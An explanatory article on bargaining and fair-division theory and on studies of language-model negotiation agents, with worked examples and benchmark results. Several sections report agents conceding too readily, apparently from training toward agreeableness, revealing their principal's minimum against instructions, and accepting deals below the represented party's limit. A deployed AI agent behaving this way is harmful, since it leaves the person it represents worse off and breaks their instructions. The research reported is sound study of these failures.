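# How language models negotiate, compromise and judge fairness, and whether fairness is represented inside them

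## What does it mean to bargain well and to divide fairly?

Bargaining is the process by which parties with partly opposed interests settle on terms that each prefers to no agreement. Fair division is the related problem of how to share goods, money or chores among people who value them differently. Both have had a mathematical theory since about 1950. Researchers and companies now use large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for both. The models haggle over prices on behalf of a buyer or a seller, negotiate the terms of a job, and propose who should get what when several people want the same things.

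"Fairness" here means fairness in dividing things. In machine learning the word often means the absence of bias against social groups, which is a different subject.

### One price

Suppose a seller will accept no less than 60 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay at most 100. Those limits are their reservation prices. Any price between them leaves both sides better off than no sale, and the difference between them, 40, is the surplus, which is the value the sale creates. The price only determines how the surplus is divided. At 80, each side gains 20. At 70, the buyer gains 30 and the seller 10, so the buyer gets three quarters of the surplus. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, write the buyer's share as (b − p)/(b − s), where b is the buyer's limit, s the seller's limit and p the price. The seller gets the remaining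 share, (p − s)/(b − s).

If a seller needs at least 100 and the buyer has only 60, no price suits both, and the right result is no deal. So bargaining well involves more than getting a lot. Bergemann and colleagues separately score whether a party ever accepts a price beyond its own limit, how much of the surplus it takes, and whether the pair closes a deal when one is possible. Improving one score can lower another. When the seller needs 60 and the buyer has 100, a seller who insists on 98 will get nearly all the surplus from a patient buyer but nothing from one who leaves.

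Even this simple case is hard because each side knows only its own limit. A buyer who admits to having 100 is likely to be asked for 99, so both sides have reason to misstate their limits, which sometimes prevents a sale that both would have wanted. Bergemann and colleagues cite Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 proof that, when limits are private, no procedure can achieve every worthwhile trade if it must also keep both sides willing to take part, give them reason to be truthful, and run without outside money. A missed deal therefore doesn't by itself prove that anyone bargained badly.

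### Trading across issues

When two sides negotiate only a price, whatever one gains the other loses, but adding a second issue changes that. Suppose Ada is buying from Ben and they must agree on a price and a delivery date. Ada scores 80 points if she gets the price she wants and 20 if she gets the date she wants. Ben scores 20 for the price he wants and 80 for the date he wants. On each issue, a term halfway between their wishes gives each of them half the points they could score on it. These points measure utility, which is how much an outcome is worth to a party.

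If they settle halfway on both issues, Ada gets 40 + 10 and Ben gets 10 + 40, which makes 50 each. If Ada gets the price she wants and Ben gets the date he wants, each gets 80.

Meeting in the middle wastes more than a third of the points Ada and Ben could have shared, even though it looks fair. Economists call an outcome Pareto-efficient when nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. The 50/50 deal is not Pareto-efficient, because both would do better with 80/80. The 80/80 deal is efficient. Ada could gain more only by moving the delivery date her way, and Ben would lose four points for every point she gained. Efficiency alone is a weak requirement, though, since a deal that gives Ada everything on both issues, 100 points to her and none to Ben, is also efficient.

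Negotiators call this kind of exchange logrolling. According to the Harvard Program on Negotiation, it requires knowing the other side's priorities as well as one's own. Priorities are usually as private as reservation prices, and a party that admits it hardly cares about the delivery date loses the chance to get something in return for giving way on it.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a test on the same pattern. Two agents divide two issues of 100 units each, and each agent values a different issue at 2 points a unit and the other at 1. Splitting both issues evenly yields 300 points in total, while giving each agent all of the issue it values more yields 400. The paper reports no results, but it predicts that models left to themselves will drift to the even split because it looks fair.

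Some issues offer nothing to trade. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) uses a negotiation between a hiring manager and a job candidate over matters such as salary, signing bonus, vacation days and start date. Their interests are directly opposed on some issues, but on others they want the same thing without knowing it. A party that treats every issue as a contest may agree to something neither side wanted.

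The number of agreements is therefore a poor measure of their quality. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), for instance, GPT-5.4 and a Claude model each agreed easily but reached deals that were both efficient and evenly split less than 9% of the time.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Usually many deals are efficient, and the parties still have to pick one. The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for picking. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, argued that two rational parties would settle on the deal that maximises the product of their gains over no deal:

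(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u is what a party gets from the deal and d is what it has without one. For the bicycle, the product is (100 − p)(p − 60). It is largest at a price of 80, where it equals 20 × 20 = 400, compared with 30 × 10 = 300 at a price of 70. Ada and Ben each get zero without a deal, so the product is 80 × 80 = 6,400 if they trade and 2,500 if they meet in the middle.

Nash listed four conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and showed that only the product rule meets them all. First, no other available deal may be better for both parties. Second, if the situation looks the same from both sides, both parties must gain the same amount. Third, if the parties would choose a certain deal from a long list, they must also choose it from any shorter list that still contains it. Fourth, multiplying all of one party's utilities by ten must not change the deal, because utility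 has no natural unit.

The proof starts by rescaling both parties' numbers so that the deal with the largest product gives each of them exactly 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, some lottery between it and the 1/1 deal would have a product above 1, and Nash counts lotteries among the available deals. All the available deals therefore fit inside a square that is symmetric between the parties and has one edge along the line where the gains add up to 2. If every deal in the square were available, symmetry and efficiency would leave only the 1/1 deal. Removing the deals that aren't actually available keeps the 1/1 deal, so by the shorter-list condition it remains the solution.

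Nash's example is a swap between Bill and Jack, who have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box. Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. The product of their gains is largest when Bill trades the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife. Bill gives up things worth 8 points to him and receives things worth 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up 4 points and receives 9, a gain of 5. The gains are unequal, but the inequality does not mean much because Bill's points and Jack's points have no common unit.

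When both sides measure their gains in money and can pay each other, Nash's rule gives them the same profit. If the points in the example are dollars, the most valuable swap is Bill's book for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 18 dollars from this swap and Jack gains nothing, so Bill pays Jack 9 dollars, which leaves each of them 9 dollars ahead.

Nash acknowledged that he was idealising when he assumed that both parties are highly rational, equally skilled, and fully informed about each other's preferences. Negotiators who keep their limits private lack that full information. In experiments with language models, his solution is therefore most useful as a benchmark for the researcher, who can see both sides' numbers.

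### Tests of a fair division

Nash's rule is one of several standards in the literature on fair division. A division is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. It is proportional if each of n people gets at least 1/n of the total by their own valuation. An equitable division makes the parties' utilities as equal as possible, and the maximin rule, which goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, makes the worst-off party as well off as possible. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) note in *Fair Like Us?* that no single notion of fairness is universally accepted.

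Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, give a small example in which the standards disagree. It has three goods that nobody can cut up, and two people. The paper numbers the goods; they are easier to follow as a painting, a clock and a desk, with Ada and Ben as the people. Ada values the painting at 45, the clock at 20 and the desk at 35. Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25. Several goods together are worth the sum of their values. There are eight ways to hand out everything:

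| Ada gets | Ben gets | Worth to Ada | Worth to Ben | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | all three | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| clock | painting, desk | 20 | 60 | 80 | 1,200 |
| desk | painting, clock | 35 | 75 | 110 | 2,625 |
| painting | clock, desk | 45 | 65 | 110 | 2,925 |
| clock, desk | painting | 55 | 35 | 90 | 1,925 |
| painting, clock | desk | 65 | 25 | 90 | 1,625 |
| painting, desk | clock | 80 | 40 | 120 | 3,200 |
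| all three | nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Each person's values add up to 100, so a proportional share is 50, and no row gives both people at least 50. No row is envy-free either, because with two people and nothing left over, anyone whose share is worth less than half to them must prefer the other share.

A perfectly equal division is possible, but it is wasteful. If Ada gets the desk, Ben gets the painting and nobody gets the clock, each has 35. Giving nobody anything is also perfectly equal. Both of them would do better at 45/65. Ada would also envy Ben when each has 35, because she values her desk at 35 and his painting at 45.

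Under the maximin rule, the best division is 45/65, since every other row leaves someone with less than 45. Ada envies Ben in this division, because his clock and desk together are worth 55 to her. The 80/40 division has the largest total, because it gives each good to the person who values it more, and it also has the largest Nash product. In that division Ben envies Ada, because he values his own share at 40 and hers at 60.

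Leaving an item unallocated can also prevent envy. If Ada gets the painting, Ben gets the clock and nobody gets the desk, Ada values her share at 45 and Ben values his at 40. Neither wants to swap, because Ada values the clock at only 20 and Ben values the painting at only 35, so Hosseini and Khanna count this division as envy-free. If Ada also gets the desk, her total rises to 80 and Ben still has 40, but he now envies her. Efficiency and envy-freeness therefore conflict over whether to leave the desk unused.

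Han and colleagues treat envy-freeness as the stricter of the two tests based on a person's own values, because someone who thinks no share is better than their own must hold at least an average share, which is 1/n of the total. This is true only if every good is given to someone. In the wasteful 45/40 division, which leaves out the desk, neither person envies the other, but both get less than 50.

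If Ada and Ben may use a lottery, as Nash's theory permits, they can get a larger product than they get from 80/40. A lottery with about a 68% chance of 80/40 and a 32% chance of 35/75 gives Ada about 66 and Ben about 51 on average, for a product of about 3,360, compared with 3,200 for 80/40. The experiments with models mostly compare definite divisions, and among those 80/40 has the largest product.

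Envy-freeness and proportionality assess each person's share using only that person's own values, while equality, maximin and the largest total compare Ada's points with Ben's, so they depend on the scale. Doubling all of Ben's recorded values would turn the 80/40 division into 80/80, making it perfectly equal and the maximin choice. The largest total would then come from giving Ben everything. The judgements about envy and the division with the largest Nash product would not change. Making everyone's values add up to the same total, as in this example, settles the scale by convention, but it does not establish that 40 points mean the same to both people.

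Envy-freeness and proportionality are often impossible to achieve when goods are indivisible, so theorists have weakened them. Han and colleagues describe a version of envy-freeness that allows envy only if removing a single good from the other person's share would end it. Both 80/40 and 45/65 pass, because removing the painting from Ada's share would end Ben's envy, and removing the desk from Ben's share would end Ada's. Another weaker test uses the maximin share, which is easy to confuse with the maximin rule. It is the most a person could secure by sorting the goods into one pile per person and then taking the worst pile. Ada can secure 45 this way and Ben 40, and both divisions give them at least that much. These tests therefore do not help in choosing between the two divisions.

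If Ada has money and a point is worth a dollar to both, a payment to Ben can resolve the conflict. Starting from 80/40, if she pays him t, she has 80 − t and he has 40 + t. Ben values her position at 60 − t, so he stops envying her once t reaches 10. Ada values his at 20 + t, so she does not envy him as long as t is no more than 30. Any payment from 10 to 30 therefore makes the division envy-free with nothing wasted. At 20, both have 60, which is equal and also the maximin choice, because a total of 120 cannot give both of them more. The product also rises to 3,600, the highest possible.

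When two people are dividing only a sum of money, and both value it alike, all the fairness tests lead to an equal split. Experimenters therefore use money games, such as the dictator and ultimatum games, to test whether a player will give up money for equality. To learn what a player means by fairness, they use goods that people value differently.

### How a model becomes a negotiator

A language model produces text in reply to text and has nothing of its own to bargain over. Researchers turn it into an agent, which is a model that acts for a party over several turns. They describe the party's situation in its prompt and connect it to an opponent through a program that enforces the rules.

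In Bergemann and colleagues' set-up, the prompt gives the model its role, its reservation price, the formula for its gain, a description of the item and the commands it may use. The prompt also includes advice on strategy, such as opening aggressively and conceding slowly, so the results reflect the prompt as well as the model. The seller posts a price and the buyer takes the first turn. On each turn, a model writes out its reasoning, which the other side never sees, and then issues up to three commands. It can make an offer, accept or reject the standing offer, send a message, look up past prices, wait or quit. The other model then sees the full history of offers and messages and takes its turn. The negotiation ends when one side accepts or quits, or after ten rounds, and the program calculates each side's gain from the final price.

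Keeping formal offers separate from messages makes it clear what price a negotiator is proposing, so researchers can compute the surplus. In free conversation, a buyer who mentions that similar bicycles sell for 70 might be making a bid, giving a hint or just describing the market. Bergemann and colleagues also set the limits so that no price is acceptable to both sides in about 35% of their scenarios, which exposes models that agree to anything.

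With several issues, a score sheet takes the place of the single limit. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) gives one party's sheet for a negotiation over five issues with four options each. The party's favourite options are worth 44 points on the fourth issue, 26 on the second and 10 on each of the rest, 100 in all, and it needs at least 62. The fourth issue has two good options, worth 44 and 27, and two bad ones, worth 3 and 0. With a bad one the party can reach at most 59 even if it wins everything else, so it has to hold out on that issue and can concede on the small ones. The prompt also tells the model that none of its lesser preferences is "worth a war". Each round, one party proposes a complete deal with one option for every issue. A proposal that fails binds nobody, but the first to pass is final, so parties who settle for a tolerable deal in an early round cannot go back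 for a better one.

The numbers in these prompts are instructions, so they are not evidence of what the model itself might value. A model that sells for less than its stated minimum may therefore have bargained badly, or it may have lost track of an instruction during a long exchange. Bergemann and colleagues accept both explanations.

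## How do language models reach a deal, turn by turn?

### The opening number

When language models haggle, the first price named is a good predictor of the final price. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, ran 100 games in which a model haggled with a copy of itself over a single item. The seller always spoke first. The seller's limit was a random number between 20 and 40, and the buyer's limit was between 60 and 80. To compare games, the researchers put every price on a scale from 0 at the seller's limit to 1 at the buyer's. The rank correlation between opening and final prices, which is 1 when ranking the games by either price gives the same order, was about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

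Anchoring is the pull of an opening number on the final agreement. The correlation is weaker evidence of anchoring than it looks, because the same two limits scale both prices. Suppose every seller opened at 50 and every game ended at 45, whatever the limits. With limits of 20 and 60, the scaled prices would be 0.75 and 0.625. With limits of 40 and 80, they would be 0.25 and 0.125. The scaled prices would rise and fall together even though the opening never changed and so couldn't have moved the final price. This is a plausible concern because the sellers' openings in these games did bunch at 50 and other multiples of 5.

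A better test is to change the opening offer and compare the final prices. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, using 161 items from a dataset of online classified ads and running 322 negotiations in each condition. In one condition they told the seller to open above its target price, without naming a number. This raised the final price by about a quarter of the gap between the two sides' targets when GPT-4o played both roles, and by about 44% of the gap with Llama 3. For one item, an apartment, the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. A seller that opened at $2,550 settled for $2,150, and one that opened at $2,750 got $2,450.

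Warning the GPT-4o buyer about the tactic of opening high undid only about a sixth of the damage. Models that reason at length before answering resisted better, though not reliably. A high opening worsened the deals of QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, less than those of Qwen2.5, and it had no effect on QwQ's deals when QwQ was warned. Without a warning, it worsened the deals of OpenAI's o1 as much as GPT-4o's. Takenami and colleagues also gave the models a satisfaction questionnaire. In 32 of the 50 cases they examined closely, GPT-4o buyers reported more satisfaction after the high opening, although the price was higher.

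These patterns are not unique to models. *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026) describes anchoring as a standard result in bargaining research, and reports that an aggressive first offer makes a deal less likely but more favourable if one is reached. Making the first offer can also help. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), the average price was lower when the buyer proposed a price first.

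### How the price moves

After the opening, each side makes concessions. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared how people and four small OpenAI models concede when bargaining over a house. The buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller needed at least $225,000. Each model negotiated against itself 100 times. The human negotiations come from an earlier dataset, and the paper does not report how many there were.

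People typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the buyer's and seller's limits. In free conversation, the median price was $225,000 for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, which left the seller with no gain. The median was $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano.

To describe the path to those prices, Shah and colleagues fitted a curve to each side's offers:

y = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

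Here x is the turn and y is the offer. The curve is S-shaped, so it can describe offers that barely change, then change quickly, then barely change again. a sets how fast the offers change, b is half the total change, c sets when the change happens, and d is the offer at its midpoint. From the curve they computed a rigidity index, 1 − 1.32/(|a|T), where T is the number of rounds. The index is near 1 when most of the concession comes in a short burst and near 0 when the negotiator concedes steadily throughout.

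Human buyers scored 0.64 and human sellers 0.72. Model sellers scored similarly, from 0.56 to 0.74, but model buyers ranged from 0.39 down to almost zero. On this measure, model buyers change their offers gradually instead of holding them and then moving, as people do.

I would not lean hard on these curves.

The negotiations lasted five or six rounds on average, which leaves few offers for fitting four parameters. It makes more sense to read d as the middle of a negotiator's range of offers than as the opening offer, which is how Shah and colleagues read it when they conclude that people open near the midpoint. The value of d is $230,500 for human buyers and $229,500 for human sellers, and a buyer doesn't open by offering more than the seller asks.

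The low prices may also have ordinary causes. The buyer prompts printed in the paper set a target of $225,000, so a buyer that keeps returning to that figure may just be following instructions. Sellers run by three of the four models also often revealed their minimum early, against instructions.

The models responded poorly to changes in bargaining position. In one set of scenarios, the prompt described either a confident seller, who was in no hurry and had a house in high demand, or a desperate one, who had to sell in a recession. GPT-4.1-nano reached a median price of $235,000 in both cases. With o4-mini, the confident seller had the stronger position but got $226,300, less than the desperate seller's $235,000.

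### Knowing what the other side wants

A deal with many terms leaves room for trades like the one between Ada and Ben. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether models make them. A buyer and a seller of a car must agree on ten terms: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories. In each trial, random weights set how much each side cares about each term. Buyers always prefer a lower price and sellers a higher one, but they might both want the same interior. Each side's score runs from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best. Qwen3-235B played both sides, and the researchers repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1. Both models write out their reasoning before they answer.

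The researchers gave the other side's priorities to neither agent, to the buyer, to the seller or to both, and ran 100 trials of each. An informed agent received a list that sorted the other side's wishes into critical, important and flexible. It also received advice to use the critical ones as leverage and never to give anything away for free. These are the results for Qwen3-235B:

| Who has the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
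|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

There is no sign that being informed helped the seller, though it should have. The buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044, which is less than two standard errors and could be chance. DeepSeek-R1 produced almost the same pattern, with the buyer up 0.070 and the seller down 0.016. The scores cover only trials that ended in a deal. If a failed negotiation counts as 0, the Qwen seller's average drops from 0.39 to 0.31 and the buyer's hardly changes, so it isn't clear that the information helped anyone in that condition.

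The agents' reasoning reflected what they had been told. A second model read the reasoning behind every turn and listed which terms the agent believed the other side cared about, and in which direction. A belief counted as correct if the term was among the other side's five most heavily weighted and the direction was right. Informed buyers passed 70% accuracy by the middle of the negotiation, and sellers improved more slowly. In one trial, before anyone had made an offer, the buyer correctly noted that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual service. The buyer also identified the trade-in value and the down payment as terms to push on, because the seller cared little about them.

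An informed agent can copy all this from its prompt, so its accuracy mostly shows that it paid attention to the prompt. But uninformed agents, which had to work it out from the conversation, also did better than chance.

To see what the agents did with their beliefs, Cosentino and colleagues gave two scores to each change of offer. The concession score measures movement toward what the agent thinks the other side wants:

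c = Σ max(0, d × Δ)

The sum runs over the terms the agent mentions in its reasoning about the other side. For each term, d is +1 if the agent thinks the other side wants more of it and −1 if less. Δ is the change in the offer on that term, on a scale from 0 to 1. The own-gain score is the average movement in the agent's favour on the terms it weights most heavily.

Suppose a seller cares most about a high price and a low trade-in value. It believes the buyer wants a lower price and cuts the price by 0.2, so its concession score is 0.2. If the same offer also lowers the trade-in value by 0.3, the seller's gain is (−0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.05. If the offer leaves the trade-in value unchanged, the seller's gain is −0.1, because it gave up some of the price and got nothing in return.

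In the Qwen experiments, an agent's own gain on turns with a concession was usually around zero or negative, and it was lowest for the side that had the extra information. Qwen sellers tended to offer what they thought the buyer wanted, while Qwen buyers tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted. With DeepSeek, both sellers and buyers were accommodating, so only the sellers behaved consistently across the two models.

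The final contracts suggest that sellers rarely made concessions that helped them later, which scoring one offer at a time could not show. When the two sides wanted different options for the car model, interior, warranty or service, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior did not get a better price in return, and the average difference was under $1,000. In 123 negotiations over sedans, the final price was much more closely tied to the first price proposed than to the weight either side put on price.

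Agents can fail to move closer to a deal even when they have to spell out their trades. Cosentino and colleagues required both sides to name, before every offer, something to concede, something to demand in return and a package combining the two. In one of these negotiations, the buyer offered to put 15% down if the seller would allow $7,000 for the trade-in. The seller answered that it could add the accessories package, but only if the trade-in returned to $5,000. Each proposal is a reasonable trade on its own, but the exchange made no progress because the seller's reply rejected the $7,000 the buyer had just asked for and didn't mention the down payment.

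The template did not make the final agreements more efficient. Among informed Qwen agents, the average distance from the nearest Pareto-efficient contract was 0.053 without the template and 0.058 with it, a difference well within the noise. The share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20% with the template. Knowing each other's priorities did help the agents find better deals. Without the template, the average distance was 0.084 when neither side knew the other's priorities, compared with 0.053 when both did. However, a seller who alone had this information gained nothing from it.

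### Saying yes

In *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026), a model sells a fixed package of car options to a simulated buyer and must decide when to stop asking for more. They have up to five rounds to agree on a price. The buyer is a program that accepts any offer at or below the hidden maximum it is willing to pay. It may respond to a higher offer by rejecting it, making a counteroffer or leaving.

Lei ran 7,500 of these negotiations with each of three models and compared the models with two simple programs. One mostly offers random prices. The other opens at about 2.2 times the list price of the options and lowers its offer in equal steps toward 1.1 times the list price.

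| Seller | Deals | Average profit | Profit per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession rule | 73% | $14,774 | $20,328 |
| Random prices | 58% | $6,572 | $11,392 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.0% | $6,749 | $6,816 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 99.9% | $5,980 | $5,988 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | $4,514 | $4,514 |

Kimi K2.6 closed all 7,500 deals in the first round, and the other two models finished in the first round at least 98% of the time. All three had been instructed not to aim only for immediate acceptance. A longer prompt that described the task more fully led DeepSeek V4 Flash to set even lower prices, and its average profit fell to $4,143. The concession rule's price multiples happen to suit these simulated buyers, so it is not a neutral benchmark. Its results still show that far more profit was available, as do those of random prices, which earned more per deal than any model.

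The problem in Lei's experiment is the price at which the models close, not their speed, because closing quickly can be rational. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studies a buyer and a seller who must agree on a quantity and a payment while delay reduces the value of the deal. Fully rational parties would need 1.25 rounds on average. The nine models tested took 2.98, and the strongest models took the longest.

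Other models give in after some resistance. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes a small model that aimed to pay $209 for an item listed at $275. It opened at $209 and eventually accepted $275. An accommodating style does not always lead to a worse result, however. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), GPT-4o agents made proposals designed to win acceptance and could still match the surplus that people achieved.

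### Why do the models give way?

One possible explanation is that the prompts push the models toward a deal. Cosentino and colleagues told both agents that "Making a deal is important!" From turn 16 they told the agents to converge, and from turn 31 to accept anything above their limit. The limit was the value of the worst contract an agent could sign, so almost any offer qualified. The agents in that study may therefore have conceded partly because they were following instructions. But buyers and sellers received the same text, so it can't explain why Qwen sellers gave way while Qwen buyers held back. Such a prompt isn't necessary either, since Lei's models rushed to close even after being warned not to.

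A reward for closing deals could also influence models earlier, during training. Bergemann and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on bargaining gave their small models a bias toward closing deals. This shows that training can produce such a bias, but doesn't establish that it did so in commercial models.

Weak planning explains some of the worst mistakes. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, the rate of agreements below a party's minimum fell from 45.9% to zero for Grok-4.1-Fast when reasoning was turned on, and from 67.8% to 14.7% for GPT-5.4-Mini. Liang and Xu's weakest group of models, two of which lack a reasoning mode, accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% or less for the stronger groups.

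Reasoning did not make the models less accommodating, though. Both of Cosentino and colleagues' models reason at length. When Lei turned on reasoning for DeepSeek V4 Pro in a run of 100 negotiations, the model still settled in one round on average. Trading well is harder than checking an offer against a minimum, because it takes a plan that still works after the other side replies rather than a single comparison. The failed template suggests that stating a trade is not the hard part. But poor planning doesn't explain why Lei's models consistently charged too little and lost almost no deals, since a seller that merely planned badly should sometimes ask for too much.

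Training to be helpful would explain the direction. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* points out that models trained on human ratings learn to agree with people, partly because raters prefer agreeable answers, and suggests that this makes them concede too early. In its simplest form, this explanation predicts that buyers and sellers will both concede easily, which fits DeepSeek-R1 but not Qwen3-235B. Takenami and colleagues gave their agents random personalities and found no relation between a buyer's agreeableness and how far a high opening moved it. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because adding a few adjectives to a prompt is a poor substitute for changing a model's training.

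The sellers' weakness may also come partly from turn order. The buyer moves first in the examples that Cosentino and colleagues print. If it always does, sellers are responding to the buyer's opening offer, and swapping the order would show how much this weakens them. To test the helpfulness explanation, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after training on human ratings, in the same game and with a prompt that doesn't urge it to close a deal. None of these studies made that comparison.

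## How good are the deals they reach?

The simplest measure of a negotiator is its deal rate, the share of its negotiations that end in a deal. This measure favours models that are eager to close, because it counts good and terrible contracts equally and penalises an agent for leaving even when that was the right choice. Researchers have better measures, but these can give conflicting results for the same contract.

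Three of the contracts that Ada and Ben might sign on price and delivery date score as follows:

| Contract | Ada's gain | Ben's gain | Joint welfare | Distance from an efficient deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway on both issues | 50 | 50 | 100 | 36 |
| Ada's price, Ben's date | 80 | 80 | 160 | 0 |
| Ada's price, Ada's date | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Joint welfare is the sum of Ada's and Ben's gains. The distance is the length of a straight line from a contract to the nearest Pareto-efficient contract on a plot with Ada's gain on one axis and Ben's on the other. The halfway deal and the one-sided deal have the same joint welfare, but only the one-sided deal is efficient, and it gives Ada the most surplus. All three deals count equally toward the deal rate.

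If Ben could get 20 points elsewhere, signing the one-sided contract would also breach his limit. Researchers count such breaches separately, because an agent that makes them leaves the person it represents worse off than having no agent. Envy is a useful measure when the parties divide things that either could have, like the painting, the clock and the desk, but it makes little sense in a house sale.

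### Scoring each skill separately

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test that measures these scores separately. The model bargains over one price against a program with a hidden limit, a hidden degree of urgency and a hidden stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Fixed rules determine what the program offers, when it accepts and when it leaves, and GPT-5.2 only puts those decisions into words. Every model plays the same 1,800 negotiations, so differences in the results come from the models and not from their opponents. In a third of the negotiations, no price suits both sides.

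When a deal is possible, a model's average share of the surplus is its deal rate multiplied by its share in the deals it closes. These are some of the results from May 2026:

| Negotiator | Deal rate | Share of surplus in those deals | Share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
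| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |
| Fixed 30% rule | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |

The fixed rule is a simple program that concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer. It ties for the best deal rate but captures only slightly more than half as much surplus as Claude Opus 4.6.

The models rank differently again on the other scores. Of the 13 models, 12 never made a deal when none was possible, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one such deal in 600 negotiations. Grok 4.20 estimated the program's hidden traits most accurately but came ninth on surplus. GLM-5.1 came second on surplus and broke an important rule in 1.3% of its negotiations, for example by making an invalid move or going beyond its own limit.

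To find out why models fall short, Zhang and colleagues calculated the best possible strategy against their program and tested whether extra information brought the models closer to it. In one condition, a model received the correct probabilities for the hidden traits, given the offers and messages so far. In another, it received the traits themselves. The probabilities closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the best strategy, while the traits closed all of it. GPT-4o-mini had a much larger gap, and 98% of it remained even when the model was given the traits.

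So a strong model could use a fact about its opponent but gained almost nothing from a well-founded probability. Facts helped less in Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations, where sellers gained nothing from knowing the buyer's priorities. This may be because a negotiator who knows the other side's limit can use it directly to decide where to stop conceding, but one who knows the other side's priorities benefits only by building a trade from them.

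Every model captured 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points less surplus when the program's wording reflected its true stance than when the wording was muted. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to models conceding too much to a friendly opponent and reacting badly to a pushy one.

The ranking barely changed when price histories of products sold on Amazon replaced the invented prices. However, these scores measure only how well one side does. When price is the only issue, whatever Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't get goes to its opponent, so a higher score doesn't mean a better deal for the pair.

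### Making the pie and dividing it

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measures both sides with cases adapted from business-school negotiation courses. Two parties exchange messages for up to six rounds. Each has a private score for every possible contract and a private fallback, which is what it gets if the talks fail. The pie is the parties' combined gain over their fallbacks. Dividing it by the largest pie that any contract in the case allows gives the share of the possible value that the pair found.

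Zhu and colleagues measured how much of the possible value negotiators found in a job offer covering salary, bonuses, start date, location, assignment and benefits. At the end of an MBA negotiation course, 23 pairs of students found 87.4% on average. Thirteen models each negotiated the same offer 20 times against a copy of themselves. GPT-5 found 96.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 95.3% and Grok 4 94.3%, all significantly more than the students. Six models found significantly less than the students, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 75.4%.

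The researchers also added a scaffold, which is software around a model that structures its work. It made the model keep notes on the talks and on what the other side seemed to want, then set goals and tactics for each round. With the scaffold, no model did significantly worse than the students, and five did significantly better. Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 90.3% and Grok 3 rose from 85.4% to 96.2%, while the strongest models' scores hardly changed.

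Those averages include only negotiations that ended in a verified agreement, and the scaffold reduced these from 240 of 260 to 222. If every failure to reach a verified agreement counts as a pie of zero, the average over all 13 models is 79% without the scaffold and 78% with it, so the improvement disappears. By this measure, Grok 3 falls from 81% to 72% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 75% to 52%, although Claude Opus 4.5 still improves. Some of the failures may be clerical, because both sides must write out matching terms in a set format at the end, but they would still matter to someone who needs a signed contract.

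To rank the models, Zhu and colleagues had different models negotiate with each other in three cases. One was another job offer, and another was a homeowner haggling with a contractor over a single price. In the third, an inventor licenses an invention to a firm for a payment now and a bonus if regulators approve it. The inventor is more optimistic about approval than the firm, so both can gain by moving some of the payment into the bonus. If the inventor puts the chance of approval at 80% and the firm puts it at 20%, a $100 bonus is worth $80 to the inventor but costs the firm only $20 in expectation.

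The ranking rests on each model's share of the pie. Every model gets a skill score θ, and model i's expected share against model j is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

with adjustments for who speaks first and who plays which role. GPT-5 came first with 0.22 and ERNIE-4.5 last with −0.36, so GPT-5 would expect about 64% of the pie between them. Speaking first was a slight disadvantage. When price was the only issue, it cut the expected share of an otherwise equal model to about 46%, although the first speaker need not be the first to name a price.

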